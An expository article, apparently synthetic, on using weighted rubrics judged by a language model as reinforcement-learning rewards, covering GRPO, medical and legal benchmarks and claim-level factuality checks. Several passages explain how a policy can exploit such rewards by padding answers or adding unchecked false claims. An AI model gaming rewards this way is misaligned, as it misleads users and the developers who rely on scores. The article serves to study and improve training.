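# Rubric criteria as rewards for open-ended answers: factual correctness, unsupported claims and instruction following

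## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text. It accounts for many recent gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

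Much of what people ask a language model has no such check. For these questions, developers increasingly compute the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer to a given prompt. A second language model, called the judge, checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number. The model being trained is called the policy.

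### Rewards that a program can check

The best-known demonstration of rewarding checkable answers comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple rule compared it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of test cases. Correct answers earned one reward, and correct formatting earned another with the same weight. The model received no other reward, and nobody graded its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

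Their algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which most work on rubric rewards also uses. The policy writes a group of answers to a single prompt (64 in the original work, 16 for DeepSeek-R1), and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

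$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. A reward of 0.7 makes an answer more likely if the rest of the group received 0.5, and less likely if they received 0.9. If every answer receives the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

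GRPO can use a reward from any source, so the difficulty with open-ended questions is finding a reward that reflects the quality of the answer. Comparing the text with a stored answer won't work, because two competent summaries of the same ten papers may not share a single sentence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of an answer in medicine or science depends on whether it is correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned. An answer can do well on some of these and badly on others.

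The older solution is a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a single score. This works for any subject on which people can state a preference. But the score doesn't show which qualities of the answer produced it, and reward models have a record of favoring length and formatting. DeepSeek's researchers used reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage. They found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. They listed the lack of dependable rewards for tasks such as writing among the method's open problems.

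### From fixed principles to a rubric for every prompt

Researchers steered models with written criteria before rubric rewards existed. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful answers with about ten principles in plain English, which the researchers, by their own account, chose in a fairly ad hoc way. A language model read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these picks, and that model supplied the reward. The principles therefore affected the policy only indirectly, and the same short list was used for every prompt.

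Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted much finer control over how a model refuses dangerous requests. They objected that a principle telling a model to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to work out what harm is. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they broke the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the answer contains a short apology or language that judges the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers multiplied each probability by a weight fitted on synthetic answers with a known ranking, then added the total to the score from an ordinary reward model.

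Two observations behind that design also apply to rubrics. Language models classify more accurately when they answer a narrow question than when they rate an entire answer against a long policy. Putting a rule directly into the reward also avoids the loss of detail that can occur when the rule is passed through a preference model. However, the method depends on a capable grader. On answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged about 44% of the propositions correctly and the largest about 94%.

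OpenAI's rules still applied to whole classes of request. The next step, a separate rubric for each prompt, came from evaluation. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes how instructions for judges slowly became more detailed, and doubts that any single paper deserves the credit. The example that later work cites most is HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, about 48,000 criteria in all. Researchers call a list written for a single prompt an instance-specific rubric, as opposed to a generic rubric, which applies to every prompt.

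HealthBench used its criteria to grade finished models. Later in 2025, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used the same kind of checklist as a training signal in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their policies outperformed ones trained on a judge's single overall score. The practice seems to have spread quickly. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the companies document the practice only partly.

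### Scoring one answer

A criterion is a statement about the answer that the judge marks as true or false, and its weight is a number for how much it matters. Desired properties have positive weights and undesired ones negative weights. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues then compute the reward as

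$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is calculated by adding the weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the undesired criteria that it avoids, then dividing by the sum of all the absolute weights. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a checkable mathematics problem amounts to a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. There are other schemes, including one in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark.

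The medical dataset, RaR-Medicine, has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. In one prompt, the model must work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of −40 mEq/L. The base deficit measures how far the blood is from its normal balance.

A program can't adequately grade answers to this question by checking only the arithmetic or the final number. The standard formula multiplies the size of the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. But the dataset's reference answer, from which the criteria derive, recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because a rapid full correction could harm the patient. A program that looked for the number 150 would give full marks to an answer containing only that number.

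Suppose an answer gives the formula, works through the calculation with the patient's own figures, and recommends 150 mEq. It does not say why the dose is so far below 780, does not interpret the base deficit, and has no warning about overcorrection. The seven criteria, in shortened form, then come out like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
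| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | 0 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | no | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | yes | 0 |

The absolute weights add up to 23 and the answer earns 16 points, so its reward is 16/23, or about 0.70.

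The criterion in the last row describes an omission, so it holds when the warning is missing, and the answer then loses a point that one more sentence would have earned. All seven criteria, including this negative one, therefore reward the answer for containing something. Several require that content to be accurate, but none penalises an error elsewhere in the text.

The reward is also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the judge in their training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three much stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. Its mistakes were more often too lenient than too strict. In science, it wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of cases and wrongly refused credit in 4.4%.

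Even with a perfect judge, the reward does not penalize a false claim that no criterion covers. For example, the answer above could also say that the infusion will raise the patient's potassium. This is false, and a doctor who believed it might do harm, since bicarbonate tends to lower potassium in the blood by moving it into cells. But no criterion mentions potassium, so all seven verdicts would stay the same and the reward would still be 16/23.

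It is worth following that sentence one step further, into GRPO. Take a group of four answers (real groups are larger):

- the original answer, with 16 points
- the same answer with the false sentence about potassium, also with 16
- an answer that adds the explanation of partial correction and the warning to the original, with 21
- an answer that has only the formula, the dose and the warning, with 11

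The mean is 16 points. The third answer has an advantage of about +1.41 and the fourth about −1.41. The first two both have an advantage of zero, so the update treats the accurate answer and the inaccurate one identically. If the potassium sentence were in the third answer instead, the update would reinforce that false sentence along with the good explanation around it, because in the basic form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage.

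Rubric training could make models more truthful or less. A policy that practises getting formulas and doses right could well become more accurate in general, including on points that no criterion covers. It could also learn that longer answers meet more criteria, and start adding false statements as its answers get longer. The reward formula doesn't determine which will happen. It trains the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and how close that comes to a good answer depends on which criteria the rubric includes.

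Anyone who trains a model this way therefore has to choose the criteria and find out whether training on them makes the model hallucinate more often or less often. To hallucinate here means to present as fact a claim that is false or that lacks support in the evidence the task allows.

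## The dimensions of quality that rubrics contain

Rubric writers usually sort their criteria into a few dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness, so they can report a model's score on each as well as its total. The best-known scheme is the one in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. Liu and Liu (2025) report in *Dissecting HealthBench* that the test's rubrics average nearly ten criteria per conversation. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that 262 clinicians from 60 countries wrote them.

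Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the axes in a test of their own company's medical assistant:

- Accuracy means that the facts agree with current clinical knowledge, and that the answer signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- Completeness means that the answer contains all the essential information, including risks and next steps.
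- Context awareness means that the answer fits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and asks for missing details when it needs them.
- Communication quality means that the answer is clear, well organized and suitably technical for its reader.
- Instruction following means that the answer does what the user specified, such as using a certain format, without compromising medical safety.

In one of their examples, a user writes that a hemophilia patient has a joint bleed that won't stop. The patient has already received clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user, within the first two sentences, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure, and 8 for recommending more clotting factor with a specific dose. It takes away 10 points if the answer never directs the user to emergency help.

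The company's assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but it gave no specific dose and didn't mention calling anyone, so it earned 7 points and lost 10. HealthBench divides the total by the positive points available, here 25, and treats a negative result as zero, so the answer scores 0 on these four criteria. The formula in the previous section also gives credit for avoided faults, so it would score the answer 7/35, or 0.20.

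### The same label can mean different things

Rubric sets in other fields divide quality differently. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) contains finance and law questions and criteria written by 182 professionals. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) covers the long reports of "deep research" agents, which search the web and combine what they find. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) uses tasks that a professional might hand to a junior colleague.

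| Rubric set | Field | Prompts | Criteria | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | medicine | 5,000 | 48,562 | accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, instruction following |
| PRBench | finance and law | 1,100 | 19,356 | accuracy, handling uncertainty, practical utility, risk disclosure, supplemental insight, instruction following; also process transparency (finance only), application of law to facts and procedural correctness (law only) |
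| ResearchRubrics | research reports on nine kinds of topic | 101 | 2,593 | explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis, use of references, communication quality, instruction following |
| ProfBench | physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 80 | 2,448 | reasoning, extraction of information, style |

In all of these sets, most criteria concern what an answer contains rather than how it reads. In ProfBench, 62.9% of criteria fall under reasoning, 34.1% under extraction and 3.0% under style. In ResearchRubrics, the two largest groups are explicit requirements (what the prompt asks for) and implicit requirements (what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a treatment).

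These labels don't reliably show what a judge checks, though. In PRBench, a statement of law counts as accurate only if it is also complete, so "legal accuracy" covers two of HealthBench's axes. The explicit requirements in ResearchRubrics also combine the two, since the answer must address every point correctly. Instruction following in PRBench includes tailoring the answer to an expert or a layperson, which HealthBench counts as context awareness. Two models' "instruction following" scores are therefore not comparable across these benchmarks.

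ProfBench's reasoning category raises a similar doubt. One of its tasks is an investment memo about a fund that raises money for vaccination. The sample reasoning criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A model could meet this criterion without reasoning, by repeating a familiar sentence.

Developers of production models disclose much less than these benchmark authors do. The technical reports that Shan and Shao surveyed only partly document the practice, so the proportions in commercial training rubrics could be quite different from those in public rubrics.

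### Completeness, correctness and relevance

Mahmoud and colleagues needed separate definitions of these dimensions because judges in part of their study graded answers without a rubric. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 on each dimension. Completeness measured how many relevant topics the answer covered, and relevance measured whether it stayed on the question. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of errors. An answer got 7 for no detectable errors, 5 for one or two minor errors, 3 for three or four errors, and 1 for five or more.

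A rubric for the question "Why does the Earth have seasons?" might require three points: the Earth's axis is tilted, the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and the tilt changes the length of the day and the height of the Sun.

An answer that makes all three points is complete, but it is incorrect if it also says that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, because the closest approach is in January. An answer that says only that the axis is tilted is correct but incomplete.

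Relevance and completeness can differ just as easily within one answer. An answer that makes all three points and then adds a page on the history of the calendar is complete but largely irrelevant. One that explains only the tilt and the opposite hemispheres is entirely relevant but lacks the third point.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the gap with two terms from information retrieval. Recall is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that an answer meets, so it is another name for coverage, the share of the required content that the answer contains. Precision is the share of the answer's own content that belongs there. To measure it, they split an answer into $n$ units of about a sentence each. They set $N_i$ to 1 if unit $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ to 1 if it is factually correct, and to 0 otherwise:

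$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i$$

Suppose an answer about the seasons has ten sentences. Three make the required points, one contains the error about July, and six discuss the calendar. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.3. The usual rubric reward measures recall, so this answer gets full marks unless the rubric has criteria against errors or padding.

Their measure of necessity also has a weakness. If the rubric omits something useful, a sentence that supplies it counts as unnecessary. For example, a sentence about how slowly the oceans warm might help a reader who wondered why summer isn't hottest on the longest day, but it would lower the answer's precision if the rubric omitted it.

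Some benchmarks explicitly measure completeness. ResearchQA has about 21,400 research questions, with criteria drawn largely from survey articles, and its score is the proportion of criteria that an answer meets. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that score as a measure of completeness rather than of surface-level correctness. In ProfBench, the judge receives the answer and the criterion but not the original question, so it can't assess whether a passage is relevant unless a criterion defines relevance.

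Commercial systems show the same separation. Sharma and colleagues found that Google's research agent met the most criteria, with a score of 67.7%, and Perplexity's met the fewest, with 56.6%. But they also report that Google's agent produces 111 citations, of which 81% are accurate, while Perplexity's produces 31, of which 90% are accurate. This means about 21 inaccurate citations for Google's agent and 3 for Perplexity's.

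Longer reports from the Google and OpenAI agents also tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (roughly 0.24 to 0.28). The extra length may have held useful information, or the judges may have favored length itself. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varied length while keeping the information constant.

Length also complicates statements about accuracy. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, 2 of them false, and another makes 40, 4 of them false. The second has half the error rate but twice as many errors, and it would get the lower mark on the scale that Mahmoud and colleagues used. "Less accurate" can mean a higher error rate or more errors, so a study's conclusion can depend on which it measured.

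### Instruction following and helpfulness

Helpfulness is rarely a separate dimension. The nearest equivalent in these sets is probably PRBench's practical utility, which covers concrete guidance such as next steps and checklists. An answer can do what the user asked without being helpful. For example, in a HealthBench conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, the user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information.

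An answer that just names migraine follows the instruction but isn't helpful, because nothing in the message supports that diagnosis and a user who believed it might ignore something serious. An answer that explains why no diagnosis is possible, lists the common causes and recommends seeing a professional is more useful, but it doesn't follow the instruction. The rubric favors the second answer, with 5 points for hedging appropriately and 5 for responding to the query and recommending professional advice. The company's assistant declined to diagnose and got all 10 points.

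The PRBench results suggest that the two qualities also vary separately across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the four best models overall, but it did very well on instruction following in both finance and law. GPT-5 had the highest scores for accuracy and practical utility. A developer who looked only at instruction following would have misjudged which model gave better professional advice.

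### What the judge has to check

Two accuracy criteria can require very different work from the judge. To check that an answer states a particular fact, the judge looks for that fact, but to check that it contains no false statements, the judge has to examine every claim in it.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore sorted criteria by what the judge must check. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement or a fabricated source. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts in RubricHub, a large training dataset, and then did the same for HealthBench. The percentages are shares of the total weight.

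| What the answer must do | Example | RubricHub (medical) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic | discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| List items | gives at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Make a specific assertion | states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Include a safety message | advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
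| Meet a standard of style | uses language that a layperson understands | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Be free of errors | contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoid a particular fault | does not invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither class. The finer divisions are probably less reliable than the two main totals. For example, one HealthBench criterion is about explaining that two groups of skin conditions overlap. The classifier put it under "listing items", although it looks more like a specific assertion. Both categories are presence-based, so this kind of mistake wouldn't change the totals.

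Whether a criterion is presence-based or absence-based doesn't depend on the sign of its weight. Like the overcorrection criterion in the bicarbonate example, the hemophilia rubric's 10-point penalty is presence-based despite its negative weight, because an answer can avoid it only by including the advice. PRBench has a negative criterion that is absence-based, which applies if the answer discusses a section of US tax law that is irrelevant to the question. The judge looks for the discussion, but the answer avoids the penalty by leaving it out.

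Some criteria both require and forbid something, for instance by requiring a recommendation but forbidding an exaggerated one. Ryu and colleagues count these as absence-based, so their count, if anything, overstates how common absence-based criteria are.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the imbalance, which is that a rubric's author can list the facts and warnings a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The instructions for writing rubrics may add to the imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their criteria to label a criterion "essential" if it covered a critical fact or safety check whose omission would invalidate the answer. Even their "pitfall" class covers omissions as well as mistakes. An author who follows these definitions will think first about what an answer might omit.

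Presence-based criteria partly test accuracy. Almost half of the weight in the medical set depends on specific assertions, and an answer that gets one of those facts wrong should lose the points for it. But a criterion of the form "states that X" doesn't check any other claim in the answer, even when its author has labeled it as a test of accuracy.

One PRBench finance question is about how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. Under "financial accuracy", one criterion awards 10 points for correctly defining the ratio by its formula, high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash outflows expected over 30 stressed days. An answer could earn those points and still wrongly claim that the bank may count company shares at their full market value. The international standard excludes many shares and heavily discounts the rest.

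A criterion can even require a piece of information without saying that it must be correct. The hemophilia rubric gives 8 points for a specific dose of clotting factor. Any specific dose meets the literal wording, so a wrong one can earn the points unless the judge decides to check it.

The claim that a criterion asks for may also be wrong, in which case the criterion rewards an error. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. Of the 985 clinical criteria that remained, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Some of the 28 may not be mistakes, because a language model did most of the comparison and guidelines can be out of date. The 28 are about 3% of the clinical criteria, so they seem a smaller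 problem than the claims that no criterion covers.

A general criterion against false statements would catch those claims, including the sentence about potassium in the bicarbonate example. In the medical set, such criteria account for only 3.6% of the weight. Each prompt there has about 26 criteria, so a single criterion would account for about 3.8% if all the weights were equal. On average, then, an answer gains roughly as much by adding one required fact as it would lose for containing false statements. The judge marks the general criterion only as met or not met, so an answer loses those points for the first false statement and no more for any others.

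## Factual correctness and unsupported claims as separate criteria

A criterion against false statements is ambiguous, because the judge might check each claim against the world or against a document the user supplied. A claim is factually correct if it matches how the world is. It is supported if the evidence the task allows, such as an attached report or web search results, backs it up.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, call the two failures factual hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, but combine them in one measure. They check a claim against the supplied document if there is one, and against reliable world knowledge otherwise. This is convenient for training, but a worse score doesn't show which failure became more common.

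### Where the two come apart

Suppose a user attaches a museum leaflet about the Eiffel Tower and asks for a summary based only on it. According to the leaflet, the tower opened in 1899 (a misprint for 1889) and was the world's tallest structure until 1930. The leaflet contains nothing about who built the tower, what it is made of or how long it took to build.

| Sentence in the summary | Factually correct? | Supported by the leaflet? |
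|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | yes | no |
| The tower opened in 1899. | no | yes |
| The tower is made of wrought iron, according to a book that doesn't exist. | yes about the iron, no about the book | no |
| Construction may have taken about five years. | the guess is wrong (it took just over two), but the sentence doesn't present it as fact | no |
| The tower was the world's tallest structure during the First World War. | yes | yes, by inference |

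A support criterion should penalize the sentence about Eiffel's company even though it is true, because the user asked for an answer based only on the leaflet. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule even where a model's outside knowledge conflicts with the document, so an answer that repeats the leaflet's date of 1899 passes and one that gives the correct date, 1889, fails. A careful human assistant would probably give the leaflet's date and add that it looks like a misprint, but a strict support criterion would penalize that useful remark.

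The sentence with the invented book makes two claims, one about iron and one about what a book contains. A judge that checks only the claim about iron will give the sentence full marks for correctness. To catch invented sources, a rubric needs a separate criterion for them, and the judge needs a way to look the sources up.

The answer presents the five-year construction time as a guess, not a fact, so it isn't a hallucination in the sense used here. But the leaflet doesn't support that figure, and the guess shouldn't earn credit under a criterion that requires the construction time.

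A supported claim can require more or less inference from the document. Under one of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested, a sentence counts as supported if the document entails it, so an answer may draw conclusions that the document doesn't spell out. The sentence about the war also relies on the dates of the war, which aren't in the leaflet. Most people would allow that much common knowledge, but not "the tower was the most visited building in Paris", which is plausible but doesn't follow from the leaflet.

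Real answers contain the same mixture. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined 30 claims by the search assistant PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. It didn't mention another seven, such as a claim about an actor's donations to charity, and some of these could be true. In one case the assistant had repeated a mistake from Wikipedia, which credited a film with several awards in one place and a single award in another.

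### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues also introduced the method that most later work follows. They observed that a single sentence is too large a unit to mark as true or false. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method has four steps, which later versions have refined:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each with one piece of information. "She was born in Oslo in 1950 and trained as a doctor" becomes three claims. Some versions also replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
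2. The system looks for evidence on each claim, in a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the results of a web search.
3. A judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" here means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score. The usual one is precision, the number of supported claims $S$ divided by the number of all claims $T$:

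$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies and had people check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose scores differed from the human ones by less than 2%.

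The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these assumptions. Legal or medical advice often doesn't. For example, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication date.

Wei and colleagues at Google extended the method to other subjects in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits the answer into facts, searches the web for each one and judges it by the results. Wei and colleagues also released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.

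FACTS Grounding, by Jacovi and colleagues, also at Google, checks answers against a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so an answer with one unsupported claim fails just as an answer with fifty does. Greetings, opinions and disclaimers don't need support.

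Several later systems make SAFE's approach faster or more selective. VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when the checker has low confidence, and keeps the evidence for reuse. It also reports a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that the checker wrongly accepts. This error matters most when the checker is used as a reward, because the policy is then rewarded for making unsupported claims.

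The original benchmarks are still in use, and Wang and colleagues tested their models on all three in 2026. FACTS Grounding received new judges in December 2025, when *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported a top score of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best score on the first version was 83.6%, but the two scores aren't comparable because the judges changed.

VeriScore distinguishes contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, but many evaluations then merge the two labels, as *DeepFact* (2026) does for its final comparison. A true claim with no evidence then gets the same label as a false one.

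Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that a factuality score can depend on the source used to check the claims. They scored biographies with VeriScore, using web search, and then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points for the models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

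Two annotators also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it seems to understate precision. Its first step, extracting claims, is also unstable, since two runs on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

### What precision leaves out

Suppose the question is why the Titanic sank and why so many people died. A good answer makes four points. The ship struck an iceberg, more compartments flooded than it could survive, the lifeboats had room for only about half the people aboard, and the water was close to freezing.

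Of three example answers, the full answer makes all four points but includes two unsupported claims. The short answer says only that the ship struck an iceberg and that this happened in April 1912. The padded answer mentions the iceberg and then describes the furniture, the menus and ticket prices.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | Required points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
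| Full | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 of 4 |
| Padded | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 of 4 |

Precision favors the short answer, because an omitted point is not a claim and can't lower the score. Counting supported claims corrects this but favors the padded answer, which has 27. F1@K, the measure that accompanied SAFE, combines precision with the supported claims counted up to a target $K$, here 10:

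$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The padded answer also scores highest on F1@K, because the metric gives the price of a ticket the same weight as the shortage of lifeboats. Only the last column, which needs a rubric specific to this question, identifies the best answer, and even its score doesn't reflect the two unsupported claims in that answer.

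The choice of $K$ also affects results. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models tested, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could change the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

Padding is common. In one biography test, every method that wrote long answers included supported but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of them. SAFE has a step that removes irrelevant claims. VeriScore omits this step because the step also removed many claims worth checking, and the audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that this concern was justified. Their relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

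Cheng and colleagues give two separate verdicts on answers about images. People wrote a list of essential and non-essential facts for each image. The coverage verdict checks whether the answer includes the essential facts, and the no-contradiction verdict checks whether anything in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. One answer about a mural passed on coverage because it included all four essential facts, but failed on contradiction because it described the artist's signature as white text inside the mural, when it was black text below.

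Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage for more questions than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%), but GPT-5 passed on no-contradiction for more (64.7% against 57.3%). A single combined score would have hidden this difference, because Gemini 3 Pro passed both for 46.1% of questions and GPT-5 for 44.1%.

### Four ways to write the criterion

A rubric author who cares about accuracy has four main options, shown here for the Titanic question.

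| Type of criterion | Example | What the judge needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact to state | States that the lifeboats had room for only about half the people aboard | only the answer, since the criterion contains the fact | every other claim |
| A specific error to avoid | Does not blame the sinking on a boiler explosion | only the answer | errors that the author didn't foresee |
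| A general rule | Contains no false statements | evidence on every claim | the number of errors |
| A support score per claim | The share of claims that the supplied sources back | the sources, and a separate check of each claim | omissions, and whether a claim is relevant |

For the two specific types, the hard part is done before training, when someone takes the facts from a reference answer or an expert. The judge then mostly compares texts, which a small, cheap model can do well.

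The general rule is the easiest to write and probably the hardest to apply. Jacovi and colleagues compared ways of prompting judges on 402 answers that people had already labeled, about one in eight of them as unsupported. The judges could read the document. When asked for one verdict on the whole answer, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the unsupported answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 95% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73%. When asked to label every sentence, they accepted 53%, 69% and 47%.

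So the per-claim approach finds more errors but produces more false alarms. Claude wrongly rejected 7% of the good answers with the first prompt and 31% with the second. The problem persists with newer judges. On the 320 answers that Cheng and colleagues used to choose judges for the second version, GPT-5 agreed with human raters 72% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed 79% of the time but caught no errors.

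Finding the exact words that lack support is harder still. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, gave models a source and an answer and asked them to mark the unsupported passages. GPT-5 found 71% of the text that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 30% of the text that GPT-5 did. A reward that subtracted points for every passage such a judge marked would apply much of its penalty to supported text.

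A judge with no document or search results has to rely on what it learned in training. It can recognize a familiar mistake about the Titanic, but it can't check what is in an unpublished report, whether an obscure citation exists, or what happened after its training ended. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and a judge without sources would probably have a similar gap. If the judge and the policy learned from similar text, they may also make the same factual errors, and the reward would then reinforce them.

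A rubric doesn't give a judge knowledge it lacks. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judge models pick the best of several answers to factual questions without giving them evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 69.1% of the time with no rubric and 65.0% with a rubric it wrote itself. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 52.2% to between 43% and 50%, depending on which model wrote the rubric. The models wrote these rubrics from the question alone, so the criteria could miss the error that distinguished one answer from another.

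Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, however. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose to 84.4% when the researchers gave it a reusable guide to judging factual questions, developed from 100 solved examples, so it evidently had more relevant knowledge than it used by default.

### Separate scores for satisfaction, coverage and support

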